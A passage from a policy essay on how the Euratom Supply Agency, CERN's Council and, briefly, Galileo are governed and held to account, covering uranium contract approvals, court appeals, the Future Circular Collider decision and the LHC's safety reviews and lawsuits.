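The central market of Article 60 gave way to a simpler procedure in 1975, when the Agency changed its rules to let users and suppliers negotiate directly and then send it the finished contract. The Agency signs the contract as a party, signs with conditions, or refuses. New rules in 2021 kept this basic arrangement.

The Agency is therefore mainly a gatekeeper, although the treaty would allow it to do more. Article 72, for example, lets it build up commercial stocks of uranium, but at the end of 2024 everything it owned was worth €1.2 million. The utilities hold the stocks, which were equivalent to 42,522 tonnes of natural uranium at the end of 2025, according to the Agency's market page.

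The Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 259 transactions in 2024, including amendments and notifications as well as new contracts. That was 17 per cent more than in 2023, and the quarterly figures for 2025 add up to 266. Utilities received 14,678 tonnes of natural uranium in 147 deliveries in 2024, which would have cost roughly €2 billion at the Agency's average prices. At the end of that year the Agency had eight administrators and nine assistants, who, according to the report, could no longer absorb the extra work by becoming more efficient.

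As part of that work, the Agency looked closely in 2024 at contracts that were vulnerable to geopolitical risk, and it negotiated specific conditions more often than before. Such conditions can limit how long a supplier has exclusive rights. Hungary, for example, wanted Russia to be the exclusive supplier of fuel to two new reactors at Paks for 20 years. The Agency signed the contract in 2015, after the parties had cut the exclusive period to ten years.

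Cases like this are easy to miss in the statistics, because a contract that the Agency has forced the parties to rewrite counts as one it signed. A utility also has good reason to give way before the Agency formally refuses, because it needs fuel by a certain date and will need the Agency's signature again.

### Appointment, instructions and money

Unlike the ECB, the Agency has to take instructions. Article 53 puts it under the Commission, which can issue directives to it, veto its decisions and appoint its Director-General and deputy. The Commission chose the current Director-General, Michael Hübel, in February 2024, and he took office that May. An acting head had run the Agency since October 2023.

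The Commission also pays most of the Agency's costs. Article 54 grants the Agency "financial autonomy" and allows it to charge a fee on transactions, but the Council postponed the fee indefinitely in 1960, according to the Euratom Supply Agency's finance page. In 2024 the Agency had its own budget of €270,000 for expenses such as travel, committee meetings, market data and a new computer system. The Commission adopted that budget and paid another €2.9 million of the Agency's costs directly, including €2.2 million for staff, who are Commission officials. A fee would have made the Agency less dependent on the Commission, but probably not dependent on the goodwill of utilities, because they cannot take their contracts to another agency.

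The Council sets the Agency's statutes by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission. The current statutes date from 2008. Changing Chapter 6 is harder because Article 76 requires all the governments in the Council to agree. They must consult the European Parliament but may ignore its opinion, so the Parliament lacks the equal say here that it has over most EU legislation.

People from the nuclear industry also have a formal role through the Advisory Committee, which links the Agency with producers, users and governments and gives opinions on its budget, accounts, work programme and annual report. According to the Agency's home page, the Committee began a new term in June 2026 with favourable opinions on the 2025 accounts and the draft annual report. Its members know the uranium trade well enough to ask good questions, but some work for companies whose contracts need the Agency's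 signature. The Committee also cannot dismiss the Director-General or overturn a decision.

One advantage of this arrangement over a council of states is that a single supervisor leaves little doubt about whom to blame. An MEP who thinks the Agency is signing too many Russian contracts can ask the energy commissioner why the Commission has not told it to stop. However, the Parliament seems very unlikely to use its power of censure over a uranium contract.

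### What outsiders can check

The European Court of Auditors examines the Agency's accounts every year. It approved the 2023 accounts but noted two more cases in which the Agency had awarded contracts worth less than €15,000 without an evaluation report. The European Parliament then granted discharge, its formal approval of how the Agency had spent its budget. This scrutiny covers the Agency's own small budget, while the costs that the Commission pays appear in the Commission's accounts. A financial audit also does not cover whether the Agency was right to sign a uranium contract worth many times its budget.

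Commercial secrecy makes that question hard for anybody else to answer. The Agency publishes a quarterly spot price only if utilities have concluded at least three suitable contracts, so that nobody can work out what one company paid. In 2025 it published a price for only one quarter. Its statistics show how much uranium came from Russia in total, but not what each utility asked for or what conditions the Agency imposed.

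The annual report goes to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and the Agency presents it to the Council's working party on atomic questions. The Austrian Parliament's entry for *Presentation of the Euratom Supply Agency (ESA) Annual report 2024* (2025) shows that the document for the October 2025 presentation bears the Council's LIMITE marking, which restricts its distribution. The report itself is public, so the restriction withheld little from the public. When MEPs ask the Commission about nuclear supplies, the Agency helps prepare the answers, so the staff who know the contracts best usually explain themselves to Parliament through the Commission, which supervises the Agency.

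### Two companies that appealed

A company can challenge the Agency without a parliamentarian's involvement. Under Article 53, the parties concerned may refer any use of the option or the exclusive right to the Commission, which must decide within a month. They can then challenge the Commission's decision in court. This helps a buyer or seller whose contract the Agency has refused. Anyone who objects to a contract the Agency has signed, such as a rival supplier or campaign group, would find it harder to qualify as a party concerned.

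Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems (KLE), which ran a nuclear power station in north-west Germany, used this route. In November 1993 it sent the Agency a contract to buy about 400 tonnes of natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL). The uranium was to come from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics that were selling uranium cheaply at the time. The Agency had ten working days to act, until 29 November, but made no decision by then. In January it issued Decision 1/94, which accepted the contract on condition that the uranium did not come from the CIS, and so removed the deal's main attraction.

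The Commission rejected KLE's complaint about the delay on 4 February 1994 and its complaint about the condition on 21 February. According to the second ruling, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994), the Agency wanted to keep CIS material to between 20 and 25 per cent of total deliveries so that the Community would not depend too much on one source. It also wanted prices to reflect production costs.

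KLE objected that nobody had told it about any quota. The Commission answered that there was no quota, only a case-by-case examination of contracts, and that an imprecise range made it easier to take individual circumstances into account. It added that KLE must have known the policy, because the Advisory Committee had discussed it more than once and KLE's representatives had attended a meeting where the Agency explained it. Such discussions are a poor substitute for a published rule, because a company still cannot work out from them whether the Agency will sign its next contract.

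The Commission had a stronger case against KLE's view that the Agency's role was "quasi notarial", meaning that it should merely authenticate what the parties had agreed. The rules expressly allowed the Agency to refuse a contract, and an exclusive right to sign would mean little if the Agency always had to sign.

KLE also argued that the Community could protect its supplies in less harmful ways, by building up emergency stocks or paying for exploration. The Commission replied that these powers belonged to it and the Council, so KLE's argument did not affect the legality of the Agency's actions. This reply was legally sound, but the Commission was hearing the appeal and was also one of the two institutions that could have used the milder measures.

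KLE then sued the Commission. The Court of First Instance ruled against KLE in February 1997, and the Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in April 1999, more than five years after the missed deadline. The judges accepted that a threat to diversity of supply could be a legal obstacle under Article 61. They gave the Agency wide discretion over commercial and nuclear policy, and looked only for a manifest error or a misuse of power.

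The Portuguese uranium producer Empresa Nacional de Urânio (ENU) had the opposite grievance. It could not sell its uranium because utilities were buying more cheaply elsewhere, and it wanted the Agency to use its powers to find buyers. When the Agency did not, ENU complained to the Commission and received no decision. ENU sued for failure to act (case C-107/91), and in February 1993 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had been obliged to answer. The Commission rejected the complaint that July, and the courts upheld the rejection in 1995 and again in 1997.

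One company complained that the Agency had intervened too much and the other that it had intervened too little, and both lost on the merits. ENU won only the right to a reply. Courts can easily tell whether the Commission has answered a letter, but they are reluctant to judge whether imports of Russian uranium are too high.

The European Union's official profile, *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)*, presents appeals to the Commission as "checks and balances". According to the profile, the Commission confirmed the Agency's decisions in the few appeals so far and did not use its veto. The Agency lists only three such decisions, all from 1993 and 1994 and all concerning these two companies.

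The Agency could have this record because it always decided well or because its supervisor never looked hard. The court judgments are better evidence of the quality of its decisions because the judges did not depend on the Commission, but they were looking only for gross errors. The scarcity of appeals doesn't settle the question either, since most companies may be content or may have settled during negotiations, as the parties to the Paks contract did. The Commission also sets the policy that the Agency applies, so it would be surprising if it often found fault with the result. The record mainly shows that the Agency does what the Commission wants, which is good evidence of control but only weak evidence of accountability.

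### Russian uranium and the power not to sign

Russia supplied 2,346 tonnes, or 15.98 per cent, of the natural uranium that EU utilities received in 2025. It had a larger share of the two services that prepare natural uranium for fuel factories, providing 24 per cent of conversion, which turns uranium concentrate into a gas, and 23 per cent of enrichment.

The CIS countries, including Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, together supplied 47 per cent of the natural uranium. That is about twice the range the Agency tried to enforce against KLE. There are good reasons to treat Kazakhstan differently from Russia today, but the Agency could change its policy this much without any amendment to Chapter 6.

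In May 2025 the European Commission's *Roadmap towards ending Russian energy imports* proposed restricting Russian supply contracts that the Agency co-signs. World Nuclear News' *EU seeks to end all energy imports from Russia* quotes the plan to restrict new contracts with Russian suppliers for uranium, enriched uranium and other nuclear materials "as of a certain date". The Commission also planned to propose trade measures to make Russian enriched uranium less attractive. *The European Commission's plan for abandoning Russian energy imports* (2025), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, interpreted the plan as a ban on both new contracts and extensions of old ones.

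The Commission had promised the nuclear measures for June 2025. That month the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, told reporters that gas would come first. He said that nuclear fuel was complicated because no country should lose its security of supply (Nuclear Engineering International; IENE, *EU Pushes Back Proposals to Curb Reliance on Russian Nuclear Fuel*). Rinaldi's *EU to present plan to phase out Russian nuclear imports in September* (2025) reported that the proposal was ready by July but that the Commission was holding it back until September for political reasons. The Commission missed that date too, and in early 2026 a spokeswoman said that preparations were under way but that she had no deadline, according to UNN's *EU prepares ban on Russian nuclear products*.

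By June 2026 the EU had still not banned Russian enriched uranium. S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026) reported that month that imports from January to April had reached €163.5 million, up from €20.7 million a year earlier. Analysts warned against reading much into the increase, since a single large delivery can distort a few months' figures. Later that summer EU officials told Reuters that there was little political will to propose a ban soon, and that they expected Slovakia, Hungary and France to oppose one. France had bought 39 per cent of its imported enriched uranium from Russia in 2025. Euronews' *EU won't return to Russian energy regardless of peace talks* (2026) reported that Jørgensen made that general promise in November, but it gave the Agency no rule for deciding which uranium contracts to refuse.

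By the end of 2025, every EU operator of Russian-designed VVER reactors had signed a fuel contract with a non-Russian supplier, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. A refusal to sign would therefore do less damage now than in 2022, when some of these operators had no other source of fuel.

It is less clear whether the Commission could order such a refusal without new legislation. Article 61 obliges the Agency to meet orders unless an obstacle prevents it, and Russian uranium is physically available, so the Commission would have to create a legal obstacle, perhaps by issuing a directive to the Agency. The KLE judgments would help the Commission, because they treat excessive dependence on one source as a valid reason for refusing a contract. But in 1994 the Commission defended the Agency by insisting that the Agency judged each contract separately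 and applied no general quota. Refusing every new Russian contract would amount to a quota of zero, and a utility that wanted only a small part of its uranium from Russia could reasonably question whether its order endangered anyone's supply.

The signature requirement would also not cover some of the trade. Under Article 75, a utility that sends its own uranium abroad for processing and takes it back only has to notify the Agency. The Court of Justice held in 2006, in a case involving Industrias Nucleares do Brasil, that processing includes enrichment. The Commission can stop such a deal only if the work would be inefficient or unsafe, or would lose material to the Community's detriment. It cannot stop a deal because of hostility to the country that does the work.

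The choice of method also determines who gets a vote. The ban on Russian gas was ordinary EU legislation, which the Parliament approved and the Council adopted in January 2026 over the opposition of Hungary and Slovakia. Amending Chapter 6 would give each of those governments a veto, while a directive to the Agency would not need a vote in the Parliament or the Council.

The Agency does have some advantages over a legislature in administering a limit on dependence, which is what diversification has meant since the KLE case. It knows how much fuel each utility has in store, and it can make an exception for a reactor that has no other supplier. Cutting off Russia's income because of the war in Ukraine is a different aim. It would burden some countries for the sake of a common foreign policy, and knowledge of the uranium market does not help anyone decide whether that is fair. The Parliament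 and the governments should make that decision openly, as they did for gas, and leave the Agency to apply it. The long delay suggests that governments can restrain the Commission without a formal veto, but they have done so in private, so voters cannot tell which of them objected or why.

### Who could stop the Agency

The Commission could stop the Agency at any time by vetoing its decisions or ordering it to act differently, but it could not stop a utility from using fuel already in stock. Utilities hold enough fuel for more than three reloads on average, and each has enough for at least one. Reactors typically refuel every 12 to 18 months, so most operators could keep running through a dispute that the Commission settled within the month that Article 53 allows, but they might run out of fuel during a lawsuit as long as KLE's.

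Abolishing the Agency's powers is much harder. Under the treaty, the Council was to review Chapter 6 seven years after it took effect, and either confirm or replace it. The Council did neither. France argued that the chapter had therefore lapsed, and traded in nuclear materials without involving the Agency. The Commission sued, and in December 1971 the Court of Justice ruled that the chapter would stay in force until the Council replaced it. The Council has never agreed on a replacement, and since it must decide unanimously, one government can keep the Agency's exclusive rights in place.

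## CERN: a laboratory governed by a council of states

CERN designs, builds and runs its own particle accelerators. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring under the border between Switzerland and France, where physicists collide beams of protons and study what comes out. CERN makes no rules for anyone outside its own sites. It is a gatekeeper for physicists, who need its approval to use its beams, but is otherwise purely an operator. Several proposals for an international AI laboratory are modelled on CERN and use its name.

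Twelve governments founded CERN in 1954. It has had 25 member states since Slovenia joined in June 2025: 20 members of the EU, plus Israel, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Its revenue in 2025 was 1,438 million Swiss francs, of which the member states paid 85 per cent, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). It employs about 2,700 staff and hosted 1,235 graduates and fellows in 2025. Most of the people who use its machines work for universities and institutes elsewhere. Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* put their number at about 13,000 when CERN had 22 member states.

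### One state, one vote

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) puts a Council of member states in charge of policy, programmes and money. Each state has one vote and may send two delegates, chosen by its government. In practice, one comes from the government's administration and the other represents the country's scientists, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. CERN is therefore an intergovernmental body, but it has a supranational element, since a government that loses the vote on the budget still has to pay its share.

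The majority that a proposal needs depends on its subject. The rules of procedure that CERN (2023) adopted for the Council list the requirements:

| Majority | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| Every member state | Admitting a new member; amending the Convention |
| Two-thirds of all member states (17 of 25) | Starting a new programme; appointing or dismissing the Director-General; setting the scale of contributions; cooperation agreements with other states; ending the membership of a state that breaks its obligations |
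| Two-thirds of the states present and voting | The annual budget |
| Simple majority of the states present and voting | Everything else |

The Council usually seeks near-unanimity, and for major decisions it may insist on consensus, meaning that no member state objects.

Each state contributes to CERN's budget in proportion to its average net national income over three years. The Council can cap a state's share or reduce it in special circumstances, such as low income per head. A state that falls about two years behind with its payments loses its vote, unless the Council accepts that the delay was beyond the state's control. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the total but has one vote, the same as Estonia. Under weighted voting, which Intelsat used, Germany would have many more votes than Estonia.

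States' financial contributions do matter at the stage before a Council vote. Before the Council voted on the progress report for 2025, the Finance Committee had to recommend it by a majority of states that together paid at least 51 per cent of all contributions. This threshold does not appear in the Convention. It lets the largest contributors delay a proposal but not block it, because the Council may vote anyway if the Committee has twice declined to recommend it.

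In practice the big contributors can delay a decision and win concessions. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 member states voted to build the LHC, but Germany and the United Kingdom held out. The Council approved the machine only in December, after France and Switzerland, which benefit most because they host the laboratory, agreed to pay extra. Chris Llewellyn Smith, the Director-General at the time, describes the negotiations in *How the LHC Came to Be* (2007).

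The Director-General is CERN's chief executive and legal representative, and usually serves for five years. Mark Thomson, a British particle physicist, took office in January 2026. He runs the laboratory from day to day, directs the staff and visiting scientists, and signs for CERN, but he cannot start a new programme. He also needs the Council's approval to choose his directors and the Finance Committee's to move money between budget headings. Article VI forbids him and his staff to take instructions from any government. CERN's member states can still direct him by voting together in the Council, whereas nobody may instruct the ECB's president, who works under a similar ban.

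### Committees and auditors

The Council relies on committees to examine proposals before it votes. The Scientific Policy Committee, made up of scientists, judges the physics. It elects its own new members without regard to nationality, subject to appointment by the Council. The Finance Committee consists of officials from national administrations, who review the budget and approve the award of contracts.

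The Audit Committee advises on risk management, ethics and internal controls. According to CERN, two Council delegates sit on it with four outside experts, and its chair reports to the Council at every session. The Council also appoints external auditors, initially for three years, to check the accounts. *Annual Progress Report status for 2025* (Brouwer, 2026) names the Portuguese Court of Auditors as the current auditor. A national audit office does not depend on CERN for its income, so its opinion is better evidence than the review the ECB hired a consultancy to do. However, the auditors mainly certify that spending followed the budget and do not judge whether the physics was worth the money.

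In June 2026 the Council approved the 2025 accounts and granted the Director-General discharge (CERN, *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council*, 2026). The European Parliament grants discharge for the Euratom Supply Agency, but at CERN the governments that approved the spending also grant the discharge.

### How much the delegates know

These powers would give the Council close control of CERN if the delegates knew enough to use them, but they have other jobs and normally receive the papers two weeks before a session. According to Favre, the Director-General prepares proposals for the Council on every subject. He is also the Council's secretary, and its president consults him on the agenda. A government that wants a paper of its own must submit a detailed request at least a month before the session.

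The Council saw the risk of this dependence in September 2001, when the management told it that the LHC would cost about 850 million francs more than planned. The delegates commissioned an outside review under Robert Aymar, a French physicist who directed the ITER fusion project, and CERN cut other research to pay for the overrun. The Council later made Aymar Director-General. It could impose consequences once it knew about the overrun, but it learned of it from the people it was supposed to supervise.

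Some delegates understand the physics as well as the staff do. Raimond Snellings, who represents the Netherlands, is a professor at Utrecht and a member of Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics (Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*). Costas Fountas, the Council's president, is also a particle physicist. The rules bar anyone on CERN's payroll from serving as a delegate, but they allow scientists whose institutes depend on its machines. Such delegates will notice weak technical arguments that a ministry official would miss, but they are less likely to ask whether Europe needs another collider at all. A ministry official may well ask that, but will probably rely on a fellow delegate who is a scientist to judge the answer.

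Voters can see only part of what CERN's Council does. In June 2026 the Council dealt with the progress report and the accounts in open session, which anyone may attend, then went into restricted session to approve the draft budget for 2027, CERN's objectives up to 2030 and the next stage of work on a new collider. CERN publishes a summary of the Council's decisions. The minutes, which show how each state voted unless the ballot was secret, go only to people entitled to attend. A Dutch member of parliament can ask the minister how the Netherlands voted, but has no official record to check the answer against.

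### The Future Circular Collider

The Council's next major decision is whether to build the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a ring about 91 kilometres round that would succeed the LHC in the 2040s. Its first stage, the FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, to measure the Higgs boson and other particles very precisely. This stage would cost about 15 billion francs, more than ten times CERN's annual revenue.

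CERN completed a feasibility study in March 2025, and a scientific committee and a cost panel reviewed it. Physicists debated the project as part of the European Strategy for Particle Physics, a plan that the Council updates every few years. The strategy group recommended the FCC-ee in December 2025, and the Council adopted the updated strategy in Budapest in May 2026. The Council has not yet decided whether to build the FCC-ee. CERN (2026) gives a target of 2028 for that decision, which should consider technical and financial feasibility and public consultations in France and Switzerland.

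Fountas (2026), in *Regrouping for success*, calls the May vote unanimous, while the news agency report in Swissinfo's *Cern* calls it almost unanimous. An abstention would explain the difference, because CERN's rules count a state that abstains as not voting.

Raising money for the collider is harder than winning votes for it. Member states' contributions should cover half of the cost, according to Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* Thomson hopes for another €3 billion from the EU, and private donors pledged €860 million in December 2025, which would leave about 4 billion francs to raise. The donors include the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, a fund set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the businessmen John Elkann and Xavier Niel. Their pledges amount to about 5 per cent of the cost and give them no vote. But the pledges are for this collider,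 so they make any other choice slightly more expensive for governments.

Germany supports the project in principle but objects to funding it from the EU's long-term budget. In the CERN Council, Germany has one of 25 votes and could be outvoted. But the EU's governments must agree on the long-term budget unanimously, and the European Parliament must consent to it, so Germany could block the €3 billion there. The United Kingdom wants to cut its spending on particle physics by 30 per cent. Because CERN cannot afford the machine without new money, the Council's rule of one vote per state is a poor guide to who can stop it.

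The Council has also narrowed its own options. The strategy group did not rank the alternatives to the FCC-ee because, it said, it could not know why the FCC-ee might fail. It recommended looking first at a reduced version with two detectors instead of four and lower maximum energies, which would cost about 15 per cent less. Some member states asked for an analysis of the options to help with their national approval procedures. The management will produce one on paper, mostly from existing documents, but Fountas reports that the Council did not support developing other designs alongside the FCC.

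Designing several colliders at once would be expensive, and the physicists' preference for this one appears genuine. But as a result, delegates in 2028 will have a detailed design for one machine and only sketches of the rest. Fountas wants the community to unite behind the project, and Thomson is touring European capitals to win support for it, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026), a Greek newspaper's report of his interview with the Financial Times. The Council itself asked the management to seek pledges. Governments will therefore hear the case for the collider from both Thomson, whom they employ to build it, and Fountas, the president of the Council that supervises him.

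Approval will need the votes of 17 of the 25 member states. The Convention lets a state opt out of a programme if it takes part in at least one within CERN's basic programme, so much will depend on how the Council classifies the FCC-ee. The Council has arranged a retreat in Tallinn in February 2027 to discuss how to govern the project. If it approves the collider, excavation could start around 2033 and physicists could begin using the machine in about 2046, so most of the ministers who decide will have left office long before anyone can judge the decision.

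### The break with Russia

Governments have imposed at least one decision that many of CERN's scientists did not want. Soviet and Russian physicists had worked with CERN since the Cold War. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Council suspended Russia's observer status, and it later decided not to renew the cooperation agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost access to the laboratory. CERN also had to replace Russian contributions worth some 40 million francs to the LHC upgrade.

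Many physicists argued that science should stay open when diplomacy fails. Others, especially Ukrainians, wanted a complete break. Nobody claimed that the experiments would go better without the Russians, and the Council decided for political reasons. It stopped short of a complete break, keeping CERN's agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, although Ukraine objected.

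The case shows that the Council can overrule the laboratory when ministers care about the outcome and understand the issue. A foreign ministry can form a view on Russia without help from physicists, but it would need a great deal of their help to decide whether a collider is safe.

### The safety of the Large Hadron Collider

Around 2000, some theories with extra dimensions of space implied that the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Critics feared that one might survive, settle inside the Earth and gradually consume it. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might turn ordinary nuclei into more strangelets on contact.

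CERN asked six physicists, most of them from other institutions, to examine these dangers. They reported in 2003 that they had found none. Five more physicists updated the assessment in 2008, shortly before the machine started. Four of them, John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann, worked in CERN's theory group, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, worked at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. A panel from the Scientific Policy Committee, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, then reviewed and endorsed their report.

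Their main argument was that nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth. To match a head-on collision with total energy E꜀, a cosmic-ray proton that strikes a proton at rest needs an energy of about

E = E꜀² / 2mc²

where mc² is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, roughly 0.94 billion electronvolts. For the LHC's design energy of 14 trillion electronvolts, E comes to about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, and many cosmic rays exceed that. By the 2008 group's estimate, the Earth has received enough of them since it formed to repeat the LHC's whole experimental programme about 100,000 times.

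The comparison with cosmic rays is incomplete. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving very fast, so an electrically neutral black hole might fly straight through the Earth. But a head-on collision between two protons in the LHC could create one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap.

Steven Giddings and Mangano addressed this in a 2008 paper. White dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would stop even a fast neutral black hole. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. If such black holes could form and grow fast enough to destroy the Earth before the Sun dies, they would have destroyed those stars already. The physicists also expected any black hole this small to evaporate almost instantly through the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974. The argument from old stars matters because nobody has observed that radiation from a black hole.

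### Three lawsuits and a law professor

Opponents of the LHC sued in several courts, none of which held a trial on the physics. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy, CERN and others in Hawaii under an American law that requires an environmental assessment before any major federal action. The judge dismissed the case that September, ruling that the project was not a major federal action because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the LHC's cost and did not control it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 on a different ground, that Wagner had no standing because his fear was speculative and an American court could not have given him what he wanted.

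In August 2008 a group that included the German chemist Otto Rössler asked the European Court of Human Rights to halt the Large Hadron Collider. CERN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the group complained against CERN's member states, invoking the right to life. The Court refused within days to order a halt. It does not normally give reasons for such refusals, and it never ruled on the collider's safety.

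A German citizen living in Switzerland tried to make the German government act against the experiments, which it could have done through its seat in the Council. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear her complaint in February 2010. The judges held that she had not coherently explained how the experiments would cause the damage, and that a general distrust of established physics could not replace such an explanation, however great the predicted harm. An administrative court in Münster rejected her case in 2012, relying on the two safety reports.

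In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson, an American law professor, considered what a judge should do if a claim of this kind got past the procedural barriers. Courts normally deal with difficult science by hearing experts. But almost everybody who can check these calculations belongs to the field whose members wanted the LHC, and a large share of them work at CERN or use its machines. Johnson also pointed out that physicists' reasons for confidence had changed. They first argued that no collider could make a black hole. When new theories suggested that the LHC might, they relied on Hawking's radiation, and when critics questioned that, they turned to white dwarfs. Each argument may be sound, but an outsider who has seen two of them replaced has some reason to be cautious about the third.

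Johnson concluded that courts had no satisfactory way to review such a risk, and suggested that they consider questions a judge can evaluate. A court could ask how new and unstable the theory was, how likely the calculations were to contain mistakes, and whether the people who assessed the risk had reasons to prefer a reassuring answer.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put part of this worry into a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The probability of a disaster is

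P(sound) × p + P(flawed) × q

where p is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is sound and q the probability if it is flawed. Suppose the argument gives p as one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake. The second term can then easily be larger than the first, and the figure of one in a billion tells us little. This does not make the LHC dangerous, since q may be tiny as well. It does mean that the public needs to know how carefully somebody looked for mistakes, which is what an independent review is for.

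The physicists would reply to Johnson that white dwarfs have survived bombardment by cosmic rays, whatever anyone's interest in CERN's budget. This is very strong evidence that the LHC is safe. It rests on astronomical observations that anyone can consult, and several lines of argument would have to fail together for the conclusion to be wrong. The LHC has also since run for more than a decade without causing the feared harm. But inferring Earth's safety from the survival of old stars takes a long calculation, which one of the report's own writers helped to make. The Council could have paid a few astrophysicists and risk analysts with no connection to CERN to look for errors in it, at a trivial cost compared with that of the machine. Endorsement by the Scientific Policy Committee was a weaker check because its members came from the same field. A future operator whose technology has no counterpart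 in nature could not make an argument like the one from cosmic rays.

Physicists had no special authority to decide how much risk was acceptable. That decision belonged to the Council, and through it to national governments. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argued in 2004 that earlier assessments of collider risks had never properly justified the level of risk they treated as acceptable. If a disaster would kill six billion people, even a one in 50 million chance of it means an expected loss of 120 lives. Few governments would license a laboratory if the risk were presented to them as that expected loss.

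### Immunity, and what replaces a court

If one of the lawsuits had succeeded, the winner would still have faced CERN's immunity. National courts normally cannot hear a case against CERN, and officials may not enter its premises without its consent. States give international organisations this protection so that the courts of one member, usually the host, cannot take control of a body that belongs to all of them. CERN's immunity comes from its agreements with Switzerland and France and from a 2004 protocol. New members generally join the protocol, as Slovenia did, according to the ratification text on the legal portal Tax-Fin-Lex. The Council can waive the immunity in a particular case.

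The leading European judgment on such immunity, *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), concerns another scientific body, the European Space Agency. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy worked at the Agency's control centre in Darmstadt as employees of other companies. When their contracts ended, they claimed that German law made them employees of the Agency. The German courts held that the Agency was immune, and the two men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them access to a court. The Court found no violation. It accepted that immunity had a legitimate purpose but required it to be proportionate, and a material factor was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. They could have gone to the Agency's own appeals board or sued the companies that had hired them out.

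The test works fairly well for people who have a contract with CERN. Staff can take disputes to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, and suppliers can go to arbitration. Governments that disagree about the Convention can go to the International Court of Justice. Someone who lives above the tunnel and fears the collider has no equivalent recourse. French and Swiss authorities supervise radiation safety at CERN under a 2010 agreement, and a neighbour could sue them for poor supervision, but neither authority was responsible for deciding whether the collider might create black holes.

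Such a neighbour might not win at the European Court of Human Rights. In 2013, in a case about the United Nations' failure to protect the people of Srebrenica, the Court held that immunity is not automatically unlawful when the claimant has no other way to seek a remedy. But the judges gave great weight to the UN Security Council's special position, so a laboratory probably could not count on the same treatment.

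### Stopping the machine

CERN's operators can switch off the LHC more easily than the ECB can switch off its payment systems. They can steer the beams out of the ring into a block of graphite in less than a thousandth of a second, and stopping the collisions doesn't delay anyone's wages, as stopping a payment system could. They stopped the machine in the summer of 2026 for an upgrade that will take about four years. The Council could stop it permanently by withdrawing its funding or ending the programme.

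A single government has less formal power, but it can leave. Notice of withdrawal normally takes effect at the end of the following financial year. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. Austria's science minister announced in 2009 that the country would leave, but the chancellor overruled him within days. One departure would not close the laboratory, although losing Germany would harm it. By contrast, the US Congress was able to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider on its own in 1993, as Canelli (2026) recalls in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*. Contractors had by then dug part of its tunnel in Texas.

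France and Switzerland could shut down CERN's equipment by cutting off its electricity, which no other member could do, because the equipment stands on their land and draws from their grids. Cutting it off would break their agreements with CERN, but no guards at CERN could prevent it. During the energy crisis of 2022, CERN ended its run two weeks early to relieve the French grid.

### Why few people complain

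CERN fails Dahl's test, as any international body would. Voters do not elect the Council's delegates, and most Europeans could not name the Director-General. Yet hardly anyone accuses CERN of a democratic deficit. Most critics of international bodies seem to care less about the lack of elections than about what a body can do to people without their consent, and CERN has very little power of that kind.

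CERN has no authority over anyone outside its sites. Its Convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, so member states gain no secret advantage over others or over their own citizens. Governments cannot suppress findings they dislike, and they lose nothing by ignoring them. The member states' contributions come to a little over two francs a year per inhabitant. Moravcsik's defence of the EU, that it lacks the means to threaten anyone, applies better to CERN.

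The defence is weaker for the new collider, because it would affect people who live nearby. Digging the tunnel would bring up about 8 million cubic metres of rock. A network of Swiss and French associations objects to this, to the collider's electricity use and to its carbon footprint. CERN's feasibility study proposes to reuse the rock in farming and construction, and projects that the collider would use about as much electricity as the present machine. In February 2026 about 100 residents met in Presinge, a village east of Geneva that would have one of the surface sites. Christina Meissner, a member of Geneva's cantonal parliament, told them she had not yet seen any of the promised consultation.

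Four months of public debates were due to begin in May. Swissinfo reports that Noé21, which leads the opposition, complained that the first events looked like one-way information sessions. The Council is supposed to take the results into account in 2028. People who live above the tunnel can pressure the French and Swiss governments, which together have two of the Council's 25 votes.

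## Galileo: a satellite system that ministers can take control of

Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system. Its satellites broadcast the exact time and data about their orbits. A receiver in a phone, ship or aircraft measures how long the signals from at least four satellites took to arrive, and uses this to calculate its position. The American Global Positioning System (GPS) works the same way, but the US military runs it, and European governments wanted a system that the United States could not switch off.

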